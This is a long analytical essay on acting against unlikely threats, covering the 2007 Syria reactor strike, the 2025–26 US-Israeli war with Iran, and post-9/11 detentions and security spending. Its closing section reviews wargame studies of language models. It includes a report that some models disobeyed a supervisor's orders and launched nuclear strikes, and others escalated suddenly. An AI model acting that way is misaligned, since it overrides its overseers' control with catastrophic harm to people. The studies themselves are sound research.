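In 2007 George W. Bush faced a case that seems to fit the doctrine well. That spring Israeli officials showed the White House photographs from inside a building near Deir ez-Zor, in the Syrian desert. The CIA had high confidence that the building was a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help, but only low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because the agency had found no plant for separating plutonium and no work on a warhead. As with Iraq in 2002, "low confidence" meant that the evidence was limited, not that the probability was low. A secret reactor with no sign of connections to the electricity grid has few peaceful uses, and most people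 would have put the probability of a weapons purpose far above one percent.

Cheney urged Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. According to Cheney's memoirs, Bush asked the others in the room whether anyone agreed with the vice president, and nobody raised a hand. Bush recalls in his own memoirs telling the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". He proposed instead to expose the reactor and use diplomacy, backed by the threat of force.

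This counts heavily against Suskind's claim that the doctrine guided American policy for years. The chance was well over one percent, the target was a single building, and Cheney, the doctrine's author, was in the room arguing for a strike. Bush nonetheless asked for the kind of finding that Cheney had called beside the point in 2001. The failure to find weapons in Iraq had presumably made Bush more careful. The doctrine may have had more influence in 2002 than in 2007, when it was one adviser's opinion.

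Olmert did not want to wait for diplomacy, since bombing a reactor after it had started running could spread radioactive material. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. Israel said nothing in public, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared the site. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that the building had very probably been a reactor.

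Syria is the strongest example for supporters of such raids. As far as anyone knows, Assad never tried to build another reactor. Civil war broke out in 2011, and three years later Islamic State overran much of the province where the reactor had stood. Bush's diplomatic alternative might have worked too, but Assad could have used the negotiations to finish the reactor.

Syria relied on North Korea for its reactor, whereas Iraq had enough scientists to start again by another method. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* similarly suggests that a precise attack may halt a programme for a time, but that a state with advanced nuclear skills may respond by intensifying its efforts, often underground. Iran in 2025 had thousands of centrifuges and a generation of trained nuclear engineers.

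### What was known about Iran before June 2025

Iran also had far more bomb material than Iraq or Syria ever did. It was enriching uranium to 60 percent purity, a short step from the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. The IAEA estimates that it had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent. By the agency's measure, that would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, as Murphy (2026) reports in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*.

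There was much less evidence that Iran had decided to build a weapon. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also said that open discussion of nuclear weapons had increased inside the regime, according to Jewish Insider's *Gabbard* (2025). She called the uranium stockpile unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, as Gandhi reports in *Iran not pursuing nukes, but uranium stockpile at its highest, says Gabbard*. The IAEA, which could still visit all of Iran's declared nuclear sites, had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

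Both sides in the argument over Iran can therefore quote the same testimony. Critics of the strikes stress that Iran was probably not making a bomb, while supporters stress how little time it would have needed if Khamenei had changed his mind. Supporters can also reasonably ask what civilian purpose Iran had for so much uranium enriched to 60 percent, when power stations generally use fuel enriched to less than 5 percent.

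Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later with its heaviest bunker-busting bombs. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Israel also killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran's government reported more than a thousand deaths, and Iranian missiles killed about thirty people in Israel.

On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day instead. In a confidential report quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency says it still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

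### The case for a second attack

Trump said that the June strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme, and for the next eight months US intelligence largely agreed. In written testimony for a Senate hearing in March 2026, Gabbard said that Iran had not tried to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium, and that the entrances to the bombed underground sites were buried and sealed with cement. Hall and Schneid (2026), in *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes*, contrast this with Trump's claim to congressional leaders on 4 March that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. On 3 March, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had said that the agency had no evidence of Iran building a bomb. Joe Kent, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned over the war, writing that Iran posed "no imminent threat".

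Gabbard omitted the passage about enrichment when she spoke, and when a senator asked why, she said that time had been short. Her *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026) describes Iran as "trying to recover" from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure and refusing inspectors access to key sites. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that she also said Iran "maintained intention" to restore enrichment. The written and spoken versions may be compatible, because a country can repair buildings and plan for the future without installing centrifuges. Neither version suggests that Iran was anywhere near being able to build a bomb in two weeks.

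When senators pressed Gabbard on whether the threat had been imminent, she answered that only the president could determine that. Her answer is close to the second claim in Cheney's 2001 remark, which separated the response from the analysis. In 2026, however, the president said that the bomb was nearly finished, not that a small chance was enough. If the quoted intelligence is right, he exaggerated the probability and so did not need a one percent rule to justify an attack.

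Supporters of both attacks face the difficulty that any success of the first weakens the case for the second. They can answer that Iran was using the time gained by the June strikes to rebuild its missiles and air defences, and that waiting until it had finished would have been foolish. This preventive argument is coherent, and it resembles the one Secretary of State Marco Rubio made about missiles and drones. But supporters who make it concede that bombing gains only a limited period, after which the attacker may have to bomb again.

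The June strikes had also made Iran's nuclear activity harder to assess. Iran did not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites, and in February 2026 it told the IAEA that normal inspections had become untenable. Before the bombing, a search that found nothing could have lowered the estimated danger, as it should have in Iraq, but afterwards inspectors could not search the sites that mattered most. Iran bears much of the blame for refusing access, but an attacker should expect a refusal and count the lost information against the raid.

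### Nine months of war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, a few days after inconclusive talks between American and Iranian negotiators. The Jerusalem Post (2026) lists Trump's stated aims as destroying Iran's missiles, annihilating its navy and keeping the country from getting a nuclear weapon. He also urged Iranians to overthrow their government.

The opening strikes hit three gatherings of senior officials within half a minute and killed Khamenei, but the government survived. His son Mojtaba became supreme leader on 8 March, and ten days later Gabbard described the regime as intact but largely degraded. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states that host them. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf states export much of the world's oil and gas. Crude oil cost about $67 a barrel before the war and rose above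 $100 several times in the first three weeks. Democrats who received classified briefings said the administration had no plan for the strait, though its closure was the best-known risk of any war with Iran.

Pakistan mediated a two-week ceasefire that began on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad failed within days, and the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports, but on 21 April Washington extended the ceasefire indefinitely. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war.

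It lasted three weeks. Michael Doran, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, explains that the two sides read the memorandum differently. Trump understood it to reopen Hormuz as an international waterway during 60 days of negotiations. Iran's Revolutionary Guards expected ships to coordinate with them and follow their prescribed routes, and they fired on vessels that didn't. The United States struck 80 targets in response on 8 July, and it restored its blockade.

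The fighting eased in August, resumed in September and continued at a lower level through the autumn. In November American forces repeatedly hit Iranian positions on Qeshm Island, in the strait, while Iran launched drones and missiles at bases in Bahrain and Kuwait. Iran struck at least 15 commercial ships under American protection in the second half of that month. By mid-November traffic through the strait was still about 65 percent below its prewar level. In early December mediators were still passing proposals between the two governments, and Iran was demanding reparations and an end to the blockade.

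The war has caused thousands of military and civilian casualties. UNICEF counted 300 children dead within the first two weeks. The sinking of one Iranian frigate killed 104 sailors, and at least 25 merchant seafarers had died around the strait by November. Israel resumed its war with Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and its strikes there killed at least 357 people on one day in April. The Pentagon had acknowledged 23 American military deaths by late October and put the military cost at $48.3 billion in November. These figures exclude the harm from higher fuel and fertiliser prices, which reached countries that were not involved in the war.

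### The missing uranium

Iran had 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. In September 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Some of it may be under rubble, and Iran may have moved some of it. The full amount would be enough for about ten weapons, so inspectors who accounted for nine tenths of it would still be missing enough for about one.

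The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in September (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). In October Grossi told the Council that Iran had a legal obligation to let his inspectors in. Iran replied that blaming it for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect (state broadcaster Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). On 6 December its mission in Vienna also rejected a proposed 3 percent ceiling on enrichment, arguing that neither the NPT nor any other binding agreement contains one.

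Iran's complaint has some merit, because inspectors had access until the bombing began. It is also convenient for a government that may be hiding the uranium. But even if Iran were not seeking a weapon, it would have reason to hide the uranium, its last bargaining chip, from countries that might bomb it. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of a weapons effort, as Saddam Hussein's obstruction was in 2002.

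In October Vice President JD Vance said that Iran must make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity for the war to end. After two bombing campaigns, the United States was still trying to negotiate limits on enrichment.

### What supporters and critics say

Zaki Shalom and Kobi Michael (2026) give the supporters' general argument in *Israel must retain the right to strike Iran first*: a small country without room to retreat cannot let its enemies choose when a war begins. If Israel announces that it will act only once an enemy crosses a fixed line, they argue, the enemy will arm to just below it. As examples of striking first, they cite 1956, when Israel attacked Egypt after a large Egyptian arms purchase, and 1967. They contrast these with 1973, when Israel held back, partly under American pressure, and suffered badly in the opening days of the war.

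The point about fixed lines is good, and it applies well to a stockpile of 60 percent uranium. The historical examples are less helpful. In 1973 Egypt and Syria were about to attack, so the strike that Israel's chief of staff wanted would have been preemptive, and it does not support striking years ahead. The 1956 war was preventive, but Israel had to give up the territory it took and was fighting Egypt again eleven years later.

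The strikes on Iran have more in their favour than this. By December 2026 Iran had no known nuclear weapon, its main enrichment plants were in ruins and many of its commanders were dead. Gabbard told the Senate in March that most of Iran's conventional ability to project power was gone, although its attacks on shipping in November suggest that much of it survived. The regime had killed thousands of protesters that January, and few people would want such a government to have a bomb. Supporters can add that a nuclear-armed Iran could have closed the strait with much less fear of the consequences.

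Critics mainly reply that there was a better alternative. The historian's blog ACOUP, in *Miscellanea* (2026), argues that successive presidents had contained Iran at low cost, and that the best result of that policy was the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted inspections and limits on its programme in return for sanctions relief. The blog grants that the deal left Iran free to arm its allies around the region, which was bad for Israel. Some of the deal's limits were also due to expire. But the stockpile that caused alarm in 2025 was uranium enriched to 60 percent, which Iran began producing only in 2021, three years after Trump had withdrawn from the deal.

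Others object to how Washington has fought the war. Small Wars Journal (2026) published an assessment that the United States entered it without a coherent theory of victory. In *The Iran War*, the military lawyer Michael Schmitt (2026) judges that the United States is losing the war despite winning nearly every engagement. That verdict may be premature while the fighting continues, but the results so far support it when measured against the stated aims. The regime is still in power, the uranium is missing, and the strait, which was open in February, is largely closed.

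The lesson that other governments draw may matter more in the long run. The threat of a strike deters a state from building a bomb only if holding back keeps it safe. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels to overthrow its leader. American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had not decided to build a weapon when it was bombed, while North Korea has dozens of weapons and nobody attacks it. Mojtaba Khamenei has much better reasons to want a bomb than his father had in 2024, but much less equipment to make one with. In the earlier example, this raises the chance of trying and lowers the chance of succeeding, and nobody can yet tell which change is larger.

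### The bomb and the war that nobody observes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are rare, according to *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey of the cases by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. In 2010 Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps published a statistical study of when states had attacked or seriously considered attacking such programmes between 1941 and 2000. They found that either was more likely when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policies were far apart and when the country building the programme was highly autocratic. Israel's relations with Iraq, Syria and Iran fit this pattern.

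In a second paper, published in 2011, Kreps and Fuhrmann examined whether such attacks slow the spread of nuclear weapons. They found that some attacks delayed a nuclear programme, either by destroying an essential plant or by making foreign suppliers more cautious, while others achieved little.

The record of these attacks is hard to describe more precisely than "mixed", because there are so few cases and because judging each one depends mostly on knowing what would have happened without the attack.

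| Case | Evidence of a weapons effort | Decision | Bomb by December 2026 | What nobody can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | Conclusive | No strike | Yes | Whether a strike would have led to a wider war |
| Iraq, 1981 | Disputed within Israel | Israel bombed the reactor | No | Whether Iraq would have sought a bomb anyway |
| Syria, 2007 | Strong for a reactor, thin for weapons | The US declined and Israel bombed | No | Whether exposure would have closed the reactor |
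| Iran, June 2025 | A large stockpile but no known decision | Israel and the US bombed | None known | Whether Khamenei would have ordered a bomb |
| Iran, February 2026 | No known rebuilding of enrichment | The US and Israel went to war | None known | Whether the talks would have secured the uranium |

Comparing the programmes that governments attacked with those they left alone does not show whether the attacks worked, because governments choose their targets. Suppose there are 40 nuclear programmes. Twenty belong to determined states, which have an 80 percent chance of getting a bomb if left alone, and twenty to half-hearted states, which have a 10 percent chance. An attack halves the chance. If governments attack ten of the determined states, four of the ten (40 percent) would still get a bomb. Of the thirty left alone, eight determined states and two half-hearted ones would get a bomb,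 or 33 percent. The attacks would appear to increase the chance of a bomb even though each one halved it.

The bias can also run the other way. If governments attacked ten half-hearted programmes and the attacks had no effect, only one of the ten would produce a bomb, compared with seventeen of the other thirty (57 percent). Useless attacks would then look very effective. This bias may make the raids on Iraq and Syria look more effective than they were. Both reactors stood above ground and were easy to destroy, and neither country had yet built the other facilities it would have needed for a bomb.

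The strikes on Iran will be open to the same dispute. If Iran has no bomb in 2036, supporters will credit the strikes, and critics will answer that it was not building one in 2025. If it has one, critics will say that the strikes drove it to build a bomb, and supporters will say that the attacks ended too soon. Historians could settle some of this with Iranian documents and testimony from Iranian scientists. Braut-Hegghammer had that kind of evidence about Iraq, but she published her findings thirty years after the raid.

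## Acting on small chances inside the United States

After September 2001, the US government acted on tens of thousands of suspicions about people inside the country. There are enough cases to count the false alarms, which is not possible with a handful of air raids.

Attorney General John Ashcroft called the approach a "preventive paradigm". *Less Safe, Less Free* (Cole, 2008) describes it as using the state's harshest powers based on predictions of what people might do, without objective evidence of what they had done. David Cole, a law professor who wrote a book of the same name with Jules Lobel, is not neutral, because he also represented one of the people the approach harmed. But the Justice Department's own inspector general, Glenn Fine, confirmed much of the account of the first arrests.

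### Held until cleared

In the eleven months after the September 11 attacks, the government held 762 foreign nationals on immigration charges in connection with the FBI's investigation, according to *Department of Justice Inspector General Issues Report on Treatment of Aliens* (2003). Agents were following thousands of leads, some of them anonymous tips about Arab and Muslim neighbours who kept odd schedules. If agents came across people who were in the country illegally, the immigration service detained them, even if the lead was not about them.

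In *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2003), Fine told the Senate that the FBI in New York, where most of the arrests took place, did not try to screen out people whom agents had met by chance, as offices elsewhere did. If an agent went to an apartment to find one man and met three others with expired visas, all three became terrorism detainees.

An unwritten "hold until cleared" policy then barred them from getting bail or leaving the country, even if a judge had ordered their deportation, until the FBI ruled out a link to terrorism. Officials expected this to take a few days or weeks. It took 80 days on average, because the FBI assigned too few people to the work and agents in New York generally moved on to the next lead.

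Holding a man for three days in case he is helping to plan a mass killing is a fairly modest precaution. Holding 762 people that long would add up to about six years in custody, but at 80 days each, the total is about 167 years. Eighty-four of the detainees spent at least 23 hours a day locked in their cells at a federal jail in Brooklyn, where the inspector general found a pattern of physical and verbal abuse by some guards. The government charged none of the 762 in connection with terrorism, according to an Amnesty International statement published in Scoop's *Post 911 detainees were deprived of rights*.

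Fine did not object to the FBI checking people it actually suspected, and he stressed how chaotic that autumn was. The New York office had to evacuate and work out of a parking garage. But at the same time, the FBI managed another precaution much better, a watch list that it sent to airlines and railways. It wrote guidelines on whom to include and quickly removed people who had no connection to terrorism.

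### None in 95,000

Cole's count covers three larger programmes. The government put more than 5,000 foreign nationals in preventive detention in the first two years. The FBI sought interviews with 8,000 young men because they had recently arrived from mainly Arab or Muslim countries. Another programme, "special registration", drew 82,000 men from such countries, whom officials fingerprinted, photographed and questioned. Cole sums up the record as "0 for 95,000" because, he says, none of these people stood convicted of a terrorist offence by February 2008.

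If one in a hundred had been a terrorist whom the government could convict, there would have been about 950 convictions. Even one in 10,000 would have produced nine or ten. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart recall that intelligence reports after the attacks put the number of al-Qaeda operatives in the country as high as 5,000. By 2005 the FBI had found no true al-Qaeda sleeper cells.

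A count of convictions can miss some real threats, since the government may prefer to deport a suspect rather than reveal secret evidence at a trial. It probably missed few here. Nearly 13,000 of the men who registered were put in deportation proceedings, but officials concluded that almost none had links to terrorism, according to a New York Times report summarised by The Pluralism Project.

Registration was also a poor way to find terrorists, because a man planning an attack had good reason to stay away. Even if he registered, officials might have learned nothing. According to the Migration Policy Institute's *New Report Shows Post-September 11 Immigration Measures Ineffective in Fighting Terrorism* (2003), most of the September 11 attackers had no criminal, terrorist or immigration record, and the actual arrests of terrorists came from intelligence work.

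The government stopped using the registration system in 2011 but did not remove the regulations until 2016. The Department of Homeland Security's *Removal of Regulations Relating to Special Registration Process for Certain Nonimmigrants* (2016) explains that the system duplicated automated records and no longer made the country safer. Other measures from the period have lasted longer, and Beavers (2026) argues in *Terrorizing Migrants* that they made possible much of the current Trump administration's campaign against immigrants.

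The case of Maher Arar, a former client of Cole's, shows how much harm one false alarm can do. In September 2002, American officials detained Arar, a Canadian citizen born in Syria, while he was changing planes in New York on his way home. After two weeks they flew him to Syria, where interrogators beat him with an electric cable and held him for a year, mostly in a cell the size of a grave. A Canadian inquiry cleared him completely, and Canada paid him about ten million dollars because it had given the Americans bad information about him.

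False alarms can also make a real threat easier to miss. Cole argues that the mass programmes created distrust in the communities whose help the police most needed, and Mueller and Stewart note that tip-offs have been crucial in many American terrorism prosecutions.

### The code in the news headlines

In December 2003 the homeland security secretary, Tom Ridge, warned of attacks that could "rival or exceed" those of 2001, and the government raised its alert level from yellow to orange. Airlines cancelled almost 30 international flights over the holidays. Eighteen months later NBC News reported that the main evidence had been a mistaken CIA analysis. Analysts thought al-Qaeda was hiding messages in the scrolling headlines on Al Jazeera, the Arabic news channel. Younge's *CIA blunder on al-Jazeera terror messages* lists the White House and Tappahannock, Virginia, a town of 2,000 people, among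 the supposed targets.

The messages came from Dennis Montgomery, who ran a small software company in Nevada and had previously claimed to have software that could catch casino cheats. The journalist Aram Roston identified him as the source in a Playboy article, which he discussed in Democracy Now!'s *The Man Who Conned the Pentagon* (2009). According to a later account by the reporter James Risen, summarised in *How a Reno casino con man duped the CIA* (Daub, 2014), French officials demanded to see the software after the groundings, and their engineers found that an Al Jazeera picture had too few pixels to contain the messages. Montgomery still says that his software was useful but that he can't give details because the work is classified.

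Grounding the flights was a reasonable response to a small chance of a real plot. Mueller and Stewart estimate the losses from September 11 at about $200 billion, so removing even a one in 10,000 chance of a repeat would be worth $20 million, or more than $600,000 for each cancelled flight.

But according to Risen, the White House also considered ordering the military to shoot down a passenger plane over the Atlantic. Suppose the plane carried 300 people and hijackers would have used it to kill another 3,000. Shooting it down would then reduce expected deaths only if the chance of an attack was above about 9 percent. At one percent, leaving the plane alone would lead to 33 expected deaths and shooting it down would lead to 300, but a government that treated the one percent chance as a certainty would still shoot it down.

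Ridge called the sources "credible", so officials seem to have believed Montgomery rather than knowingly acted on a small chance that he was right. But a low standard of proof makes such a mistake more likely, because officials then have little reason to test a contractor's software before acting on it.

### Smallpox

In January 2003 the government began vaccinating health workers against smallpox in case terrorists released the virus. Nobody in the world had caught the disease for about 25 years. Officials hoped to vaccinate 500,000 health workers within weeks, and then up to 10 million police officers, firefighters and other emergency staff, according to California Healthline's *Studies Examine Adverse Events in Government Smallpox Vaccine Program*. By the end of the year they had vaccinated 39,213 people, or 8 percent of the first target, according to the CDC's *Adverse Events Following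 Civilian Smallpox Vaccination*.

Of the 37,901 people who had received the smallpox vaccine by October, 100 reported a serious medical problem afterwards. CIDRAP News' *Study shows few serious problems among smallpox vaccinees* (2005) reports that the problems included 21 cases of inflammation in or around the heart and six heart attacks, two of them fatal. The vaccine may not have caused the heart attacks, since they were apparently no more common than among comparable unvaccinated people.

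At the same rate, vaccinating 10 million people would have led to about 5,500 cases of heart inflammation. The rate in the armed forces was much lower, about one in 12,000, which would have meant around 800 cases. In June 2003 a federal panel advised against extending the programme to emergency workers because of the heart problems (PBS, 2003).

The smallpox vaccination campaign was not foolish just because no attack came. A hospital with a few vaccinated nurses could treat the first patients safely while others got their shots, and vaccinating those nurses had few downsides. Vaccinating 10 million people would have required a much better reason to expect an attack.

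The health workers could also decide for themselves whether to be vaccinated. According to *Smallpox more fear of vaccine than of attack*, CDC head Julie Gerberding told the Senate that people generally attributed the low turnout to fear of side effects and a belief that an attack was unlikely. By contrast, the detainees in Brooklyn had no say in whether the danger justified what happened to them.

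### Fear and small probabilities

One reason officials and voters accept such measures is probability neglect. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when an outcome arouses strong emotions, people concentrate on how bad it would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is.

The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested this by asking people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an imaginary experiment. When the risk was losing $20, the median offer was $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance, which is close to the expected loss in each case. When the risk was a short, painful but harmless electric shock, people offered $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance and $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance, which is close to treating a one percent chance as a certainty.

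Fear may not be the whole explanation, because anyone can work out one percent of $20, whereas a shock has no obvious price. Sunstein ran a more realistic test, asking 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times higher, the average offer rose by 173 percent if the cancer was described plainly, but by only 81 percent if the description was gruesome. The difference fits the theory that fear makes people less sensitive to probability, but it was not statistically significant. The evidence is better that people handle small probabilities badly even when they are calm. In one study that Sunstein cites, people offered about the same for insurance against a risk of one in 100,000 as against one in 10 million.

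Officials have data and staff to help them do better, but the Department of Homeland Security built a similar mistake into its scoring. Mueller and Stewart cite a congressional research report which found that the department often rated a possible target by adding two scores: up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the damage an attack would do, and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. A dam that nobody would attack could score 80, while a small shop that terrorists were certain to bomb might score 25. If the department had multiplied the two scores, the dam would have scored zero.

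Frightened people can also put themselves in more danger. Mueller and Stewart give one estimate that 2,300 more Americans died on the roads by the end of 2003 because fear of flying and the nuisance of airport screening led people to drive instead.

### Who gets the blame

An official may lose his job for letting a terrorist go, but probably won't for holding an innocent man for 80 days. The journalist James Fallows, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, observes that a politician who supports more security "can never be proven wrong". If no attack comes, the politician can say the measures worked, and if one does, that the country needed more of them. A politician who wants less security will get the blame for any later attack.

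Career incentives could produce a one percent threshold even if nobody neglected probability. If a missed threat would do an official's career 99 times as much damage as a false alarm, he would minimise his own expected loss by acting once the chance of a threat reached one percent. That calculation leaves out almost everything that happens to the detainee.

Mueller and Stewart doubt that the political pressure is so strong. Relative to their size, Britain, Canada and Australia spend less than half as much on domestic security as the United States, and their politicians don't seem to suffer for it. Ronald Reagan pulled American troops out of Lebanon after a bombing killed 241 of them in 1983, and he easily won re-election the next year. But that attack was abroad, and voters might have been much less forgiving of a president who relaxed airport security after 2001 and then lost another plane.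 Officials still respond to the blame they expect, even if they overestimate it.

### The price of the whole effort

Mueller and Stewart also tested whether the extra spending on domestic security was worth it. By 2009 federal, state and local governments were spending about $75 billion a year more than before the attacks. The benefit is the expected loss from attacks multiplied by the share that the spending prevents. They assumed that older security measures and a more alert public already cut the risk by half, and that the new spending removed another 45 percent, an estimate they consider generous.

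Preventing 45 percent of a $100 million loss is worth $45 million. The spending would therefore break even only if, without it, there would be 1,667 such attacks a year, more than four a day. If each attack caused a larger loss, fewer would be needed to break even.

| Kind of attack | Loss from each | Number needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| A car bomb like the one that failed in Times Square in 2010 | $100 million | 1,667 a year |
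| The London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | About one a year |
| A nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal in New York | $5 trillion | One in 30 years |

Each row assumes the spending prevents only one kind of attack, which understates the spending's value. Suppose a typical year without it would bring ten car bombs, one attack like London's, a 10 percent chance of another September 11 and a 1 percent chance of the nuclear bomb. The expected loss would be $76 billion, and preventing 45 percent of that would be worth $34 billion, still less than half the cost.

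Two thirds of that expected loss comes from the nuclear bomb. If its chance were 3 percent a year, the benefit would rise to $79 billion and the spending would pass. The result therefore depends heavily on a number nobody knows, and a worried official could defend the whole budget by choosing a slightly higher one. Mueller and Stewart answer that anyone who fears a nuclear attack should spend the money on preventing one, whereas most of it goes to guarding against much smaller attacks. They are right, and the 45 percent is also hard to believe for a nuclear bomb if the money mostly pays for things like airport screening.

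Mueller and Stewart accept that particular measures may be worthwhile and want the government to test each one, but it seldom did. Auditors called for a cost-benefit analysis of airport body scanners, which would cost $1.2 billion a year, and Mueller and Stewart found no sign that the department carried one out.

### What the measures may have prevented

According to Suskind, an al-Qaeda cell came within weeks of releasing hydrogen cyanide in the New York subway with a mubtakkar, a device designed to spread the gas in a confined space. Commonweal cautions that Suskind seems to have relied almost entirely on Tenet and other CIA sources. If the story is true, al-Qaeda was still trying to kill large numbers of Americans at home, and officials were right to fear another attack. But the plot is a poor example of successful prevention, because by Tenet's account Zawahiri called it off himself.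 American security may have influenced his decision, but nobody has shown that it did.

Other attackers got further. One man tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe in 2001, and another tried with a bomb in his underwear in 2009. Passengers and crew stopped both. A street vendor reported the smoking car in Times Square. Mueller and Stewart credit these successes to public alertness, which costs taxpayers nothing. A defender of airport screening could reply that screening forced the two airline bombers to use bombs small enough to hide in their clothes, and that neither bomb worked properly.

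American courts also convicted at least 549 people on charges related to international terrorism between September 2001 and the end of 2016, according to a government report described in Security Magazine. Cole's figure of zero covers only people caught up in the three mass programmes, so the two figures are consistent. Some of the 549 may not have been dangerous either. When Cole was writing, the government claimed more than 200 convictions in "terrorism-related" cases, but the Washington Post found that only 39 involved a terrorism charge. Most of the rest were for offences such as fraud or lying to an agent.

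Registration could not have caught most of the people who were dangerous. New America's *Five Problems with the DHS/DOJ Report on Foreign Terrorist Entry* quotes a leaked Homeland Security draft, which found that most foreign-born extremists had probably radicalized several years after arriving. Nearly half had come to the country before they were 16.

The best-known argument for the measures, which Ridge made when he left office, is that no attack on the scale of 2001 has followed. This is some evidence that the measures worked, but it is weak because such attacks were always rare. Suppose the chance of one was 5 percent each year without the new measures. The chance of getting through 25 years without an attack would then be 28 percent, or 53 percent if the measures halved the risk. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the measures halved the risk or did nothing should now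 be about 66 percent confident that they helped. That person still could not tell which of them had helped, whether the detentions, the locked cockpit doors or the pursuit of al-Qaeda abroad.

When investigators uncover a plot, there are usually arrests, weapons or a trial. The absence of any terrorism convictions among 95,000 people is therefore good evidence that the mass programmes were bad at finding terrorists. It is much weaker evidence about whether they deterred anyone, because a man who hears about the arrests and gives up his plan leaves no record.

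Deterrence would have had to be remarkably effective to justify the cost. Mueller and Stewart calculate that terrorism would have to kill more than 3,000 Americans a year before each person's risk approached the level regulators normally treat as unacceptable. They estimate that even if every plot exposed in the United States between 2001 and 2011 had succeeded, the toll would have been much lower than that.

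## What language models choose when offered a first strike

Early experiments gave little support to the hope that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would judge a first strike more calmly than officials do. One might expect them to because fear of blame helps explain why officials act on unlikely threats, and language models have no careers to protect.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run imaginary countries that could sign trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. The models made more peaceful moves than hostile ones, but they tended to escalate, often suddenly, and in rare cases launched a nuclear attack. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites another 2024 experiment, in which models handling a crisis between the United States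 and China were more aggressive than human experts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes tests of 12 somewhat later models. Some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not make the models safer.

All of those models are now old. The wargames were also so complex that it was hard to tell what had pushed a model towards war.

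### Suspected weapons as a reason for war

A simpler method is to describe one decision and change one detail at a time. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) does this with a case that closely follows Iraq in 2003. The model plays the leader of a nuclear-armed power. Another country has been under sanctions since a war twelve years earlier, and intelligence services warn that it "may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction". More than 200,000 troops stand ready to seize its capital. The model outputs a number from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade). The war would be preventive, because nothing in the case suggests that the other country is about to attack, although Chupilkin calls it preemptive.

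Chupilkin varied seven details, such as the odds of a quick victory, and gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, each of the 128 combinations 100 times. The mean score was 32.7, and 18 percent of the answers were above 50. High odds of victory and high public support each added about 24 points. High civilian deaths lowered the score by only 6 points, about as much as a severe economic shock, while international condemnation lowered it by 10. The effect of civilian deaths might have been larger with a bigger contrast, since "high" meant at least 10,000 and "low" meant up to 5,000.

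A warning that a country may be rebuilding such weapons surely implies more than a one percent chance that it is. A model that followed the one percent rule would have treated the weapons as certain and leaned towards invading whenever victory was likely. GPT-4o mini did not do this, since Chupilkin's estimates imply a score of only about 30 when victory was likely but public support was low. The suspicion of weapons may have made little difference, because the mean score was also 32.7 in another case, which resembles Russia's invasion of Ukraine and involves no such suspicion.

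Four other models, also old by now, faced only the Ukraine-like case. Their mean scores ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by Anthropic. Claude's score rose by 19 points when the opportunity to attack was about to disappear, which is the usual motive for preventive war. The same detail added less than 3 points to GPT-4o mini's score in the Iraq case.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) repeated the exercise with 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their average willingness to start a war was 20.7 out of 100, and the odds of success influenced 17 of them more than any other factor did. But this war was meant to force another government to change its policy, so the lower average does not show that newer models are less willing to attack over suspected weapons.

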